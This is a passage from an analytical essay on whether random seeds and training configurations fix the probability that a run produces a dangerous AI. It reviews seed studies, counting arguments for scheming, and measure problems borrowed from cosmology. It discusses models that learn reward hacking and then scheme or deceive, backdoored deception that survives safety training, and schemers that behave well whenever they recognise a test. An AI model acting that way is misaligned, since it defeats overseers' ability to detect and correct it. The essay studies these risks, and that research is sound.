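Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the source of this randomness in the ten PolyPythias runs at each size. Attention is the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence by finding the earlier copy. Some of the small models never learned to do this, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. The ability appeared suddenly, at different training steps for different seeds, and at the same time as suitable attention patterns. Copying the patterns of up to sixteen attention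 heads into a checkpoint from just before the change gave that checkpoint most of the ability.

If a seed mostly affects when a model finds a pattern, the differences between seeds should shrink with longer training, and what looks like high path dependence may partly result from stopping early. It is unknown whether this holds for more complex abilities, because all the language models in the study had fewer than a billion weights. Even ten successes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the same formula as before.

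### Repeated runs that measure goals and misalignment

The most direct evidence that a seed can change what a system pursues comes from a toy maze. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line. They simplified the maze to cut a training run from 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes, and trained 100 agents that differed only in the seed. They then gave each agent a choice between a line of another colour and a yellow gem.

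When the line was red, most agents went for the gem. When it was green, many went for the line and others for the gem, and both groups navigated the maze competently. The explanation seems to be that the network receives images as separate colour channels. A yellow pixel is bright in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can learn to spot the line through either one. Training rewards both solutions equally, and the seed influences which one the agent finds. For this configuration and this choice of goals, the seed measure assigns substantial weight to both outcomes.

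In a larger sample of 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. This preference appeared across 1,000 mazes and was not a fluke of measurement, though the researchers were looking for oddities across eleven tests, so it isn't surprising that some agent stood out. If the true share of such seeds is 1 in 512, a study with ten seeds would miss them 98% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 1,530 runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that similar outliers are possible in large models, and that running such experiments on frontier models would be infeasible.

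Safety experiments on language models have to use far fewer runs, so researchers need to be careful about what they count as an observation. If they train one model with method A and one with method B, and ask each 10,000 questions, the error bars will be tiny but will apply only to those two models. To compare the methods, they need several runs of each, with each run counted as one observation.

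Jose and Stastny (2026) counted this way in *Shallow Beliefs*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 70 billion weights on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, then measured how often it schemed or deceived people in unrelated scenarios. In some runs, they first trained the model on 200 million tokens of synthetic documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. This was supposed to prevent wider misalignment but seems to have increased it. The four runs with the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them had scores between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, and only one of them picks the four highest scores. If the documents made no difference, this result would have a probability of 1/126, or 0.008. Nine runs were enough because the difference was larger than the variation between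 seeds.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when to speak up in a conversation, to study whether its stated reasoning could help people oversee it. Two reward schemes gave scores of 0.520 and 0.549, against 0.536 before training. Scores varied by at least as much when they repeated the training with other seeds, so they treat the three scores as indistinguishable. With only one run per scheme, they could easily have mistaken the effect of the seed for that of a better reward.

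Several experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested twelve open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, with two fine-tuning seeds each. Two models became misaligned with both seeds and three more with only one. Each of these three moved towards misalignment with both seeds, but the shift was statistically significant with only one. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, shifted by 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other on a ten-point scale. Some of the apparent path dependence therefore comes from turning a continuous score into a yes or no, and the same would happen with any definition of D that uses a threshold.

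Two seeds are weak evidence about a probability. Even if both lead to misalignment, the share of seeds that do so could be as low as 22%, which would still produce that result about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Model size predicted misalignment better than the seed did, since only models with more than 200 billion weights became misaligned with both seeds.

Other results suggest that the configuration matters more than the path training takes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports an attempt to reach a different solution to one fine-tuning task by varying the learning schedule. None of the schedules gave a clearly better-aligned model with an equally low training loss, which hints at low path dependence. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. These findings are compatible, since nearly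 all seeds could give the same result under one configuration and the opposite result after a small change to the data.

The training data can also be a source of randomness. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents with every combination of three random draws of training data and eight training seeds. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the variance came from the draw of the data and from differences between runs that neither factor explained. In one setting, 7 of 23 runs failed badly, so a single run had about a 30% chance of failure. An earlier failure that had looked like a limit of the method was probably a chance failure of this kind. By contrast, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that results varied little across five runs on freshly sampled documents, compared with the effects under study.

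If the software draws the training data at random, that draw belongs in s. Leaving it out would make P(D | c) look closer to 0 or 1 than it is. If the developer has already collected the data, the data belongs in c.

Most of these safety experiments have another feature in common: they start from a single pre-trained model and repeat only the later training. They estimate

P(D | c, this pre-trained model),

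which is the right quantity for a developer who has finished pre-training and is about to start reinforcement learning. It can differ greatly from P(D | c), the quantity for a developer who has yet to start. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the refusal behaviour of two models had an average correlation of 0.984 if they shared a pre-training run and 0.811 if their pre-training seeds differed, and runs that repeated the same pre-training seed agreed barely more than runs with different ones.

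### When the same seed gives a different model

A seed fixes the random numbers in a run, but not always the results of its arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the terms. In standard double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in the rounding, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and may add up the partial results in whatever order they arrive. Two runs with the same seed can therefore get slightly different sums, and each run's next training step starts from its own result.

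*Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reported that image classifiers trained with the same starting weights and data order came out different. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes training a small network 1,000 times from identical inputs, with a single operation whose order could vary. The runs produced 1,000 different sets of weights, all with similar losses. Small differences can also grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model.

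The 1,000 similar losses suggest that models with different weights can have similar dispositions. But similar loss or accuracy doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that models trained on two types of GPU can have the same accuracy and still make very different predictions. The settings that fix the order of operations on one type don't carry over to the other, because each type divides up the work differently.

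Developers can remove this variation if they accept slower training. Deterministic training is becoming standard in industry, according to *DASH* (2026), although it can reduce training speed by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling recovers part of the lost speed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one method reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. DeepSeek wanted determinism partly to trace loss spikes to their causes, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of its software as minimal. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* notes that exact repetition is now possible in reinforcement learning too.

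Where the order does vary, the outcome depends on a third thing besides s and c. Let h stand for everything in the hardware that affects the order of operations. For a given seed, D may then happen with some values of h and not with others, and

P(D | c) = the average, over all seeds, of P(D | s, c).

Each P(D | s, c) can now lie between 0 and 1, but it needs a measure over h, and the code doesn't specify one. The method of arbitrary functions would help if tiny differences in timing switched the outcome back and forth finely enough, but nobody has shown this for a dangerous disposition.

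The problem is less serious for estimating P(D | c) than for defining it. Runs with fresh seeds on the same kind of cluster sample the seed and the hardware together, so the limits in the table apply to the combined probability as long as the runs are independent and conditions stay the same. If hardware alone varies the results as much as new seeds do, knowing the seed hardly helps a developer predict how the run will turn out.

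### From small models to a frontier run

The experiments with hundreds of seeds used mazes, arithmetic and artificial grammar, or replaced a few layers of a small language model. The largest model that PolyPythias pre-trained repeatedly has 410 million weights, roughly a thousandth the size of the largest K2 model. For models near the frontier, the published evidence is a handful of fine-tuning runs per configuration.

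Model size is part of c, so a small model's seed measure belongs to a different configuration from a large model's. Extrapolating from one to the other requires an assumption about how P(D | c) changes with scale, and the existing results are mixed. Larger models' next-token predictions vary less across seeds, and larger models acquire simple abilities more reliably. Yet emergent misalignment after training on insecure code was more common in the larger models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. Less variation across seeds would not be reassuring if the resulting models shared a dangerous disposition.

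Even a developer who could afford 300 runs would face a difficulty that none of these numbers include. The limit of 1.0% assumes that the developer can tell which models are dangerous. If tests detect a dangerous model only with probability d, a run looks harmless with probability 1 − dp, and the upper limit becomes

(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d,

or 100% if that is smaller. With 300 apparently harmless runs, the limit is 2.0% if the tests catch half of all dangerous models, but 99% if they catch one in a hundred. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could measure their agents' goals by putting a gem and a line in the same maze. A schemer would behave well in any test that it recognised as one, so d might be close to 0 for exactly the models that matter most, and additional seeds would only produce more models that pass.

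## Counting possible models as a guide to what training produces

Safety researchers cannot use repeated training runs to count schemers that pass every test, so some have tried to estimate the share of such schemers without training any models. They ask what kinds of model would score well in training and how many possible models there are of each kind.

### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith discusses two versions of this argument in *Scheming AIs*. An episode is the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit, and a beyond-episode goal is about what happens after it ends. The strict version runs as follows:

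1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any beyond-episode goal and still get high reward, because behaving well now helps it gain power later.
3. Therefore, more possible schemers than non-schemers get high reward.
4. Therefore, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith finds a hazier version of the counting argument more convincing. He argues that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up as a schemer that gets high reward, so without some further reason to think training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

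The step from 3 to 4 needs a measure. Suppose that N(S) possible schemers and N(H) possible harmless models get high reward, and let w(S) and w(H) be the average probability that training produces any particular one of each. Then

P(schemer) / P(harmless) = [N(S) / N(H)] × [w(S) / w(H)].

Premise 3 is only about the first ratio. If there are 999 schemers for every harmless model and all have equal weight, the probability of a schemer is 99.9%. If the average harmless model has 999 times the weight of the average schemer, the probability falls to 50%, and if it has a million times the weight, to about 0.1%. The hazy version gives no value for either ratio, but it still depends on the second not being small enough to cancel the first.

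### The principle of indifference

The usual reason for setting the second ratio to 1 is the principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The trouble is that the result depends on how we describe the possibilities. Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. Draw a chord at random in a circle of radius 1. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? A chord is longer than that side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre, but there are several ways to be indifferent about chords:

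- If both endpoints are equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference, the answer is 1/3. Put a corner of the triangle at the first endpoint, and the second must fall on the third of the circumference between the other two corners.
- If the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the answer is 1/2.
- If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the disc, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint must fall in a smaller disc of half the radius and a quarter of the area.

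The same thing happens with quantities in a training run. Suppose all we know about a learning rate is that it lies between 0.00001 and 0.001. If we are indifferent about the rate itself, the probability that it exceeds 0.0001 is about 91%. If we are indifferent about its logarithm, which is how engineers often think about learning rates, the probability is 50%. We have even more freedom in how we divide up goals. If we are indifferent between "schemer" and "not a schemer", the probability of scheming is 1/2. If we are indifferent over a list with one entry for each thing a model might want, it is nearly 1. "Helping users" may count as one goal, or as a million slightly different ones that weigh users' interests differently.

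Bertrand's question has a definite answer once someone specifies how to draw the chord. For example, choosing the endpoints with two spins of a pointer gives 1/3. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make a similar point about coins and dice, which land evenly because people design them to. They conclude that the success of the principle of indifference in games of chance is no evidence for it as a general rule.

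Carlsmith replied with cases in which nobody designed anything to be fair. If one of a town's 1,000 inhabitants is a murderer, and we know nothing else, it seems sensible to give each inhabitant a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000 of being the murderer. He asks what Belrose and Pope would use instead of indifference. This is a reasonable challenge, since everybody has to start from some prior. But the town has an obvious list to spread the probability over, because murderers are people and the detectives would all count people the same way, while no such list exists for possible goals.

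### A parallel argument about addition

Belrose and Pope's main objection is that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary machine learning. A network that has learned a real pattern must give specific answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised its training data can give any answers. There are therefore far more possible memorisers, so by this reasoning training should produce one.

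One example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. If the numbers run from 0 to 9,999, there are 10,000² = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from questions to answers. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions match all 992 training examples.

Belrose and Pope found that standard software can't compute the share of these functions that get more than half of the new questions right, because the share is too small. But we can find an upper limit by hand. Let M be the number of new questions, about 100 million.

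1. There are at most 2^M ways to choose which questions the function gets right.
2. For each choice that includes at least half of the questions, the share of functions that get all of those right is at most 19,999^(−M/2).
3. The total share is therefore at most (2/√19,999)^M, or about 0.0141^M, which is less than 1 in 10^184,000,000.

If training picked one of these functions with equal probability, nobody would ever see a network learn to add from 992 examples. Yet networks trained on that many examples do generalise to new problems. Solutions that generalise badly also exist, and can be close to good ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded failure on a separate set of examples, and found networks that classified their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many of these networks had weights close to those of an ordinarily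 trained network that got 98.5% of new cases right.

This refutes the measure that gives equal weight to every function that fits the training data. It does not show which measure is right, or what the right one implies about scheming. A defender of the counting argument can also say that the argument was always about goals rather than functions.

### Are goals the right thing to count?

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks we can rescue the principle of indifference by restricting it to explanatorily basic variables. If X explains Y, we should derive our initial probabilities for Y from those for X. For cubes made in a factory, for example, we might ask whether the machinery sets the side length or the volume. On this view, counting goals could be legitimate while counting functions is not, if a model's goal explains its behaviour. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's principle and also argue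 that it would not help.

They call the required view goal realism. On this view, a model has a "goal slot", and we could swap the goal in it while the rest of the model went on working out how to achieve whatever goal it held. They think training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model that can pursue any goal must keep a lot of knowledge that its actual task never requires. Their alternative is goal reductionism, which holds that a model learns many habits triggered by different situations, and that "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour.

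They add that even an explicit internal objective may not be what the system as a whole pursues. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If N becomes huge, the system finds plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never to operate. It doesn't start blackmailing the administrators to cancel all surgery.

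Carlsmith answered that explicit goals clearly explain some behaviour. Someone might buy a plane ticket, for example, because she wants to go to New York and has worked out that the ticket will get her there. If future models plan like this, their goals will explain their behaviour in the same way. In any case, his report was only about goal-directed models.

The plane ticket example is a good reply to reductionism, but it doesn't restore the counting argument. Huemer's rule applies indifference only to something basic, and a finished model's goal is not basic, because the starting weights, the data and the training procedure explain it. If the rule supports indifference about anything in a training run, it is the random numbers that go into it.

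### Was it reasonable to expect overfitting?

Carlsmith accepts that his reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting, which means memorising without learning the pattern. He thinks this was the right attitude for somebody who did not yet know how networks behave. He uses the example of a man named Bob to show why one such failure need not discredit the method. Bob lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that he ate out on Saturday, we should put a high probability on Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. The count misled us about his leisure, but that is little evidence about where he eats.

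The absence of overfitting is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also prevents scheming. Carlsmith says he has not yet heard a convincing account of what that might be. The obvious candidate is a bias toward simple solutions, but some people argue that schemers are simple, so this bias might not prevent scheming.

The restaurant example, however, relies on a link between the number of restaurants and what a typical resident chooses. Cities have many Chinese restaurants because many people like to eat in them. If a billionaire had opened 900 of the 1,000 and those 900 stood empty, we could infer much less about Bob from the count. The number of goals we can imagine for a schemer has no similar link to what training tends to produce.

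### Counting programs

Hubinger, whose talk on deceptive alignment used a counting argument, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He agrees that counting functions does not work, but he would count algorithms instead, including every way of writing each one. Suppose a network can store one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If a table of memorised answers takes up half of this, the other 4 million bits can be filled in 2^4,000,000 ways. If a general rule needs only 8,000 bits, there are 2^7,992,000 ways to fill the rest with material that makes no difference in training. This count favours the general rule by a factor of 2^3,992,000.

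This is close to a standard construction in computer science, in which a universal computer reads an endless tape of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability that the tape begins with a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the probability. Solomonoff's theory of induction uses a prior of this kind.

Hubinger then applied the method to scheming. He assumed that a schemer and an aligned model need the same number of bits for their knowledge of the world and for their ability to plan, so that only the objectives differ. The simplest aligned objective takes a bits. A schemer needs l bits to specify that it has some long-term objective, and the bits after that can say anything, because any long-term objective will do. The ratio of the weights is

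2^(−l) / 2^(−a) = 2^(a − l).

If a is 30 and l is 20, schemers have 1,024 times the weight of aligned models, and the probability of a schemer is 99.9%. If a is 20 and l is 30, the probability is 0.1%. The result depends on whether l is smaller than a, and no one has measured either. Hubinger acknowledges that people could contest the assumption that l is smaller, but he thinks it is probably true. He sees the absence of overfitting as a reason to worry, because it suggests that training favours short, general strategies, and deception may be one.

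Belrose answered that this measure is not indifferent, because it gives short programs exponentially more weight than long ones. Hubinger replied that the exponential weighting follows from being indifferent about each bit. Both are right, because a measure that is uniform over tapes is very uneven over programs, which is another case of Bertrand's problem. Belrose's more important objection was that facts about Turing machines, the idealised computers in this theory, need not apply to neural networks. In a separate discussion, Belrose expected the bias of neural networks towards "simple" functions to have nothing to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, as the simplicity of Lewis's best system depends on the language used to state it.

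Hubinger replied that he used program length only to show how to count correctly, and that a more realistic measure would be better. He was willing in principle to count over the weights of actual networks, but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it. Belrose wanted to use the distribution from which the software draws a network's starting weights, and would no longer call the result a counting argument. By this point they largely agreed about which measure would be relevant, but disagreed about whether they could learn anything from a cruder one in the meantime.

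### The same dispute in 2026

Writers on the forum LessWrong returned to this question in May 2026. The opening essay used Bertrand's paradox to argue that "random" means nothing until we know the sampling process. It compared a list of goals to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Counting goals may distort our picture of the space of possible minds, much as the map badly distorts relative areas.

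One reader objected that how we describe minds hardly matters, because friendly minds occupy a tiny share of the space under almost any description, unless somebody deliberately builds friendliness into it. The essay's author replied that this objection is itself a counting argument, applied to ways of describing minds. It relies on a measure over those descriptions, and nobody has said where that measure comes from.

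The author also gave an example from biology. Probably very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet clever land animals usually have legs, because evolution does not draw sequences at random. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that selects for harmlessness as reliably as evolution selected for legs.

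The initial count may matter little, as the objecting reader's numbers show. In an illustrative estimate, the reader gave a random superintelligent network a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, but raised this to about 20% for one built from a pre-trained language model and to perhaps 50% after further training. Nearly all of the final figure comes from beliefs about training. The author conceded that counting gives some evidence, though less the further the count is from how developers actually train models.

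### The volume of weights behind each function

Belrose preferred the distribution of starting weights, which gives each function a measure equal to the share of the distribution that computes it. Different weights can compute the same function, and some functions are computed by many more weights than others.

A network with only two weights, u and v, shows how this works. It receives two numbers, x and y, and answers "yes" if ux + vy is positive and "no" otherwise. The software draws both weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. For the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the answers depend on the signs of u, v and u + v respectively.

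| Answers to (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | Share of the starting distribution |
|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 1/4 |
| no, no, no | 1/4 |
| yes, no, yes | 1/8 |
| yes, no, no | 1/8 |
| no, yes, yes | 1/8 |
| no, yes, no | 1/8 |
| yes, yes, no | 0 |
| no, no, yes | 0 |

Suppose the training data label both (1, 0) and (0, 1) "yes". Two of the eight functions fit, and they differ only on the new input (1, 1), so counting functions gives a 50% probability of "yes" for that input. Measuring volume in weight space gives 100%, because no weights produce the function that outputs "no" for (1, 1). The network generalises this way because of how its weights determine its answers, which is fixed before training.

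The volume hypothesis is the idea that something similar explains why large networks generalise. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported early evidence that gradient descent finds a given function about as often as random sampling of the weights would, keeping only the samples that fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this much more thoroughly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images and treated each pattern of answers as a separate function, so there were 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible functions.

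They trained the network a million times from different starting weights and counted how often training produced each function. Hardly any random set of weights would fit all 10,000 images, so they approximated random sampling with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that networks approach as their layers get wider. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed within a factor of ten, although the average function had a probability of only 10^−30. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the new images on average, and the Gaussian process misclassified 1.61%.

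Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other small networks trained on film reviews, radar data and pictures of clothes. They concluded that gradient descent behaves, to a first approximation, like Bayesian sampling in which the starting distribution is the prior and training discards what does not fit the data. They also found smaller differences that depend on the optimiser and settings such as the batch size.

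A factor of ten is negligible beside 10^30 when the aim is to explain generalisation, but for a developer who wants to know P(D), it is the difference between 5% and 0.5%. The experiment also compared behaviour on new images of the same kind as the training images, whereas a schemer differs from a harmless model mainly in situations that training does not include.

### What more recent measurements add

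In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) tried to measure such volumes directly. They moved a trained network's weights in random directions and recorded how far they could go before its behaviour changed noticeably. They used these distances to estimate the probability that weights drawn from the initial distribution would fall in the region around the trained network. For a language model with 31 million weights, the estimate was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

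They also trained image classifiers with an added penalty that made them generalise badly, much as Goldstein's group had done. By the end of training, these networks occupied a smaller volume than normal ones, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of the training, though, they occupied a larger volume, and this changed only when they began to overfit.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. The earlier network with a single weight w shows one reason. Suppose w starts with a standard deviation of 1 and k is 1, so the loss is w²/2. The Bayesian posterior is proportional to exp(−w²/2) × exp(−w²/2), which has a standard deviation of about 0.71. Gradient descent with very small steps shrinks w by a factor of e^(−t) after training time t, so at t = 5 the standard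 deviation is only 0.007. Scherlis and Belrose prefer a weaker version, in which volume determines which low-loss region training ends up in, but not where within that region.

Even this could fail to match what training produces. Suppose starting weights are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Training takes every starting point below 8 to a region of good solutions 0.1 wide, and every point above 8 to another region 1 wide. If we drew weights at random and kept only the good solutions, about 9% (0.1/1.1) would be in the narrower region, but training ends there 80% of the time. The probability that training produces a function is therefore given by the volume of starting weights that training turns into that function, not by the volume of weights that compute it. With the order of the data included, the volume of starting weights is the seed measure. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating this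 volume in future work, and hope that such methods will eventually help detect scheming.

Comparing the models' volumes is hard because the numbers are so extreme. If two models with 31 million weights differ in volume by a factor of ten, their exponents might be 360,000,000 and 360,000,001. The simplest estimator is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude. The improved one is more accurate, but Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close it comes to the true volume. It can apparently detect a large difference, such as the one between a normal network and a network trained to generalise badly, but the odds of a schemer could depend on differences far too small for it to detect.

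### When a count is evidence

A count of possibilities supports a conclusion if we have independent grounds for limiting how unequal their weights are. If the average harmless model has at most K times the weight of the average schemer, the odds of a schemer are at least the ratio of schemers to harmless models, N(S)/N(H), divided by K. With 1,000 schemers for every harmless model and K = 10, the odds are at least 100 to 1. When the possibilities are equally weighted seeds, K is 1 and counting gives the exact odds. For functions that fit the same training data, Mingard and colleagues found probabilities that differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so we can conclude almost nothing from a ratio of 1,000 between the counts.

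Without a limit on K, a counting argument's conclusion only restates the measure it started with. The same can happen with arguments from simplicity. If "simple" means "short in a language that gives likely models short descriptions", then, as Belrose and Pope point out, calling schemers simple only repeats that they are likely. A count can still support the weaker claim that good performance in training is compatible with many different motives, and so does not by itself rule out scheming. In a well-known video game experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and an agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Placing the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this, although countless strange goals would still have fitted the data. A schemer might be harder to correct in this way, since it would collect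 the coin wherever it was.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at 0.1% or less. Justifying a number that low takes evidence that training actively avoids schemers, not just a refutation of the argument for a high number. As evidence, they briefly argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must switch abruptly from good behaviour to bad on a subtle cue. Hubinger cited an experiment as evidence against this. Researchers deliberately trained language models to misbehave on a cue, and the deceptive reasoning survived safety training in the larger models. A critic objected that a habit deliberately trained into a model may be harder to remove than one that arises on its own in training. Experiments could settle this dispute, since it is about what training does.

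## The objection that nothing fixes a measure over unrepeated histories

A laboratory that draws its seeds from a physical source of noise knows how much weight each seed should get. It has no such source for its choice of data and reward, for what its engineers will do during the run, or for the state of the world outside. These things also affect whether the run ends in D, so there is a simple argument that the run as a whole has no objective probability of a dangerous outcome:

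1. Before the staff choose a configuration, P(D) is an average of the seed probabilities P(D | c) over all the configurations they might choose, each with its own weight.
2. A device draws the seed, but no process draws the configuration, the staff's decisions or the surrounding world.
3. Only a process that draws the possibilities can fix their weights.
4. Therefore nothing fixes these weights, and somebody has to choose them.
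5. Different reasonable choices lead to very different values of P(D).
6. A probability has to be a single number.
7. Therefore nothing fixes the probability of D.

Suppose the staff have only two options, a lenient reward scheme under which 90% of seeds lead to D, and a strict one under which 2% do. If the lenient scheme has weight w, then

P(D) = w × 0.90 + (1 − w) × 0.02.

P(D) is 0.108 if w is 0.1, 0.46 if w is 0.5, and 0.812 if w is 0.9. Further research on seeds would not narrow this range. An error of 0.01 in both seed probabilities changes P(D) by at most 0.01, while moving w from 0.1 to 0.9 changes it by about 0.70.

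Staff usually choose a configuration by debating it, copying a competitor or settling on something under a deadline, and none of these fixes a value for w. If they instead rolled a ten-sided die and used the lenient scheme only on a one, w would be 0.1, and 0.108 would be as legitimate a chance as any derived from random seeds.

### After the staff have chosen

Suppose the staff have now picked a reward scheme, but nobody knows whether it leads to D with 90% of seeds or with 2%. The average in step 1 is no longer needed, because the configurations they rejected play no part in this run. If the run is sealed and a device will draw the seed, the chance of D is either 0.90 or 0.02, and the objection does not apply to that chance.

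It does leave a question about w, which is now the developer's credence that the scheme is of the bad kind. A credence can exist without a sampling process, and evidence can correct it. The following table shows how confident a developer should be, after some harmless runs with the same configuration and fresh seeds, that the next run will end in D.

| Initial w | No earlier runs | One harmless run | Three harmless runs |
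|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.8% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 46.0% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 81.2% | 44.1% | 2.8% |

Three runs are enough to bring the developers almost into agreement. At the frontier they would have to rely on smaller models, which provide less direct evidence. They would still be in a much better position than before the staff chose a scheme, when harmless runs under the strict scheme would be no evidence of which scheme the staff would pick.

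So the objection is strongest while a run is still some way off and people haven't decided what it will consist of. It also has some force later if the run is open to outside influence, because no randomizing device selects the engineers' interventions or the contents of the live internet.

### One universe and several measures

Cosmologists have a purer form of the same problem. Curiel (2015) begins *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology* by noting that cosmologists constantly discuss how probable the features of the cosmos are, even though there is only one cosmos and nobody can repeat its evolution. One such feature is inflation, a brief period of extremely fast expansion in the early universe. Inflation would explain why the universe is so uniform and nearly flat, but the explanation is less satisfying if inflation was itself improbable.

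In the 1980s Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart proposed a measure over entire universes, modelled on the Liouville measure. As Gibbons and Turok (2008), in *The Measure Problem in Cosmology*, describe it, the aim was a measure that is positive, depends only on the dynamics, and respects the symmetries of the theory without any ad hoc additions. In the simplest case the universe is flat, the same everywhere, and contains a single field φ with mass m that can drive inflation. Apart from the direction in which φ is changing, two numbers then identify a whole history. They are the size a of the universe and the value of φ at the moment when the expansion rate reaches some chosen value H. The weight of a small patch of histories is proportional to

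√(6H² − m²φ²) · a² da dφ.

The field has a limited range, but *a* can be any positive number, and the integral of *a*² from zero to infinity is infinite. The total weight of all universes is therefore infinite. Hawking and Don Page pointed out in *How probable is inflation?* (1988) that the universes that inflate have infinite weight and so do those that don't, so dividing one weight by the other gives no answer.

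The usual remedy is to count only universes up to some size, calculate the share that inflate, and then let the maximum size grow. Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, use whole numbers to show why this is risky. Even numbers make up half of the whole numbers in their usual order, but only a third in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on. Rearranging a series of training runs caused the same problem for hypothetical frequentists.

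Carroll and Tam (2010), in *Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, found that inflation can be very probable in simple models, while Gibbons and Turok found it extremely improbable. Schiffrin and Wald reproduced both results from the same measure by applying the cut-off at different times.

With an early cut-off and Carroll and Tam's values for m and H, φ can be anything between about −471,000 and 471,000. Inflation multiplies the size of the universe by roughly e^N, where N is φ²/4, so the universe grows by a factor of at least e^60 only if φ is more than about 15.5 away from zero. Nearly all the allowed values meet this condition, and the probability of that much inflation is about 0.99996.

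If we instead apply the cut-off late, by limiting the universe's size at the end of inflation, a universe that expands by a factor of e^60 in each direction counts only if its initial volume was smaller by a factor of e^180. The probability of that much inflation then falls to roughly e^(−180), which is less than 10^(−78).

The probability of inflation also depends on which universes we include. Carroll and Tam thought perfectly uniform universes were a poor guide to that probability. When they allowed for irregularities and considered only universes that look realistic at a later stage, they calculated that inflation occurs in fewer than one in 10^66,000,000 histories.

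Training configurations can produce the same kind of discrepancy, because a data set can be of any length. Suppose that large-model designs need ten times as much compute per token as small-model designs, and that either can use any data set. If we count all configurations with up to a certain number of tokens, the two kinds of design are equally common. If we instead count all configurations that fit a certain compute budget, the large models' longest data sets are a tenth as long as the small models'. Because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, the large models' share is practically zero, however large the budget. We can't avoid cut-offs by giving every configuration the same probability, since infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

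### Why removing the infinity is not enough

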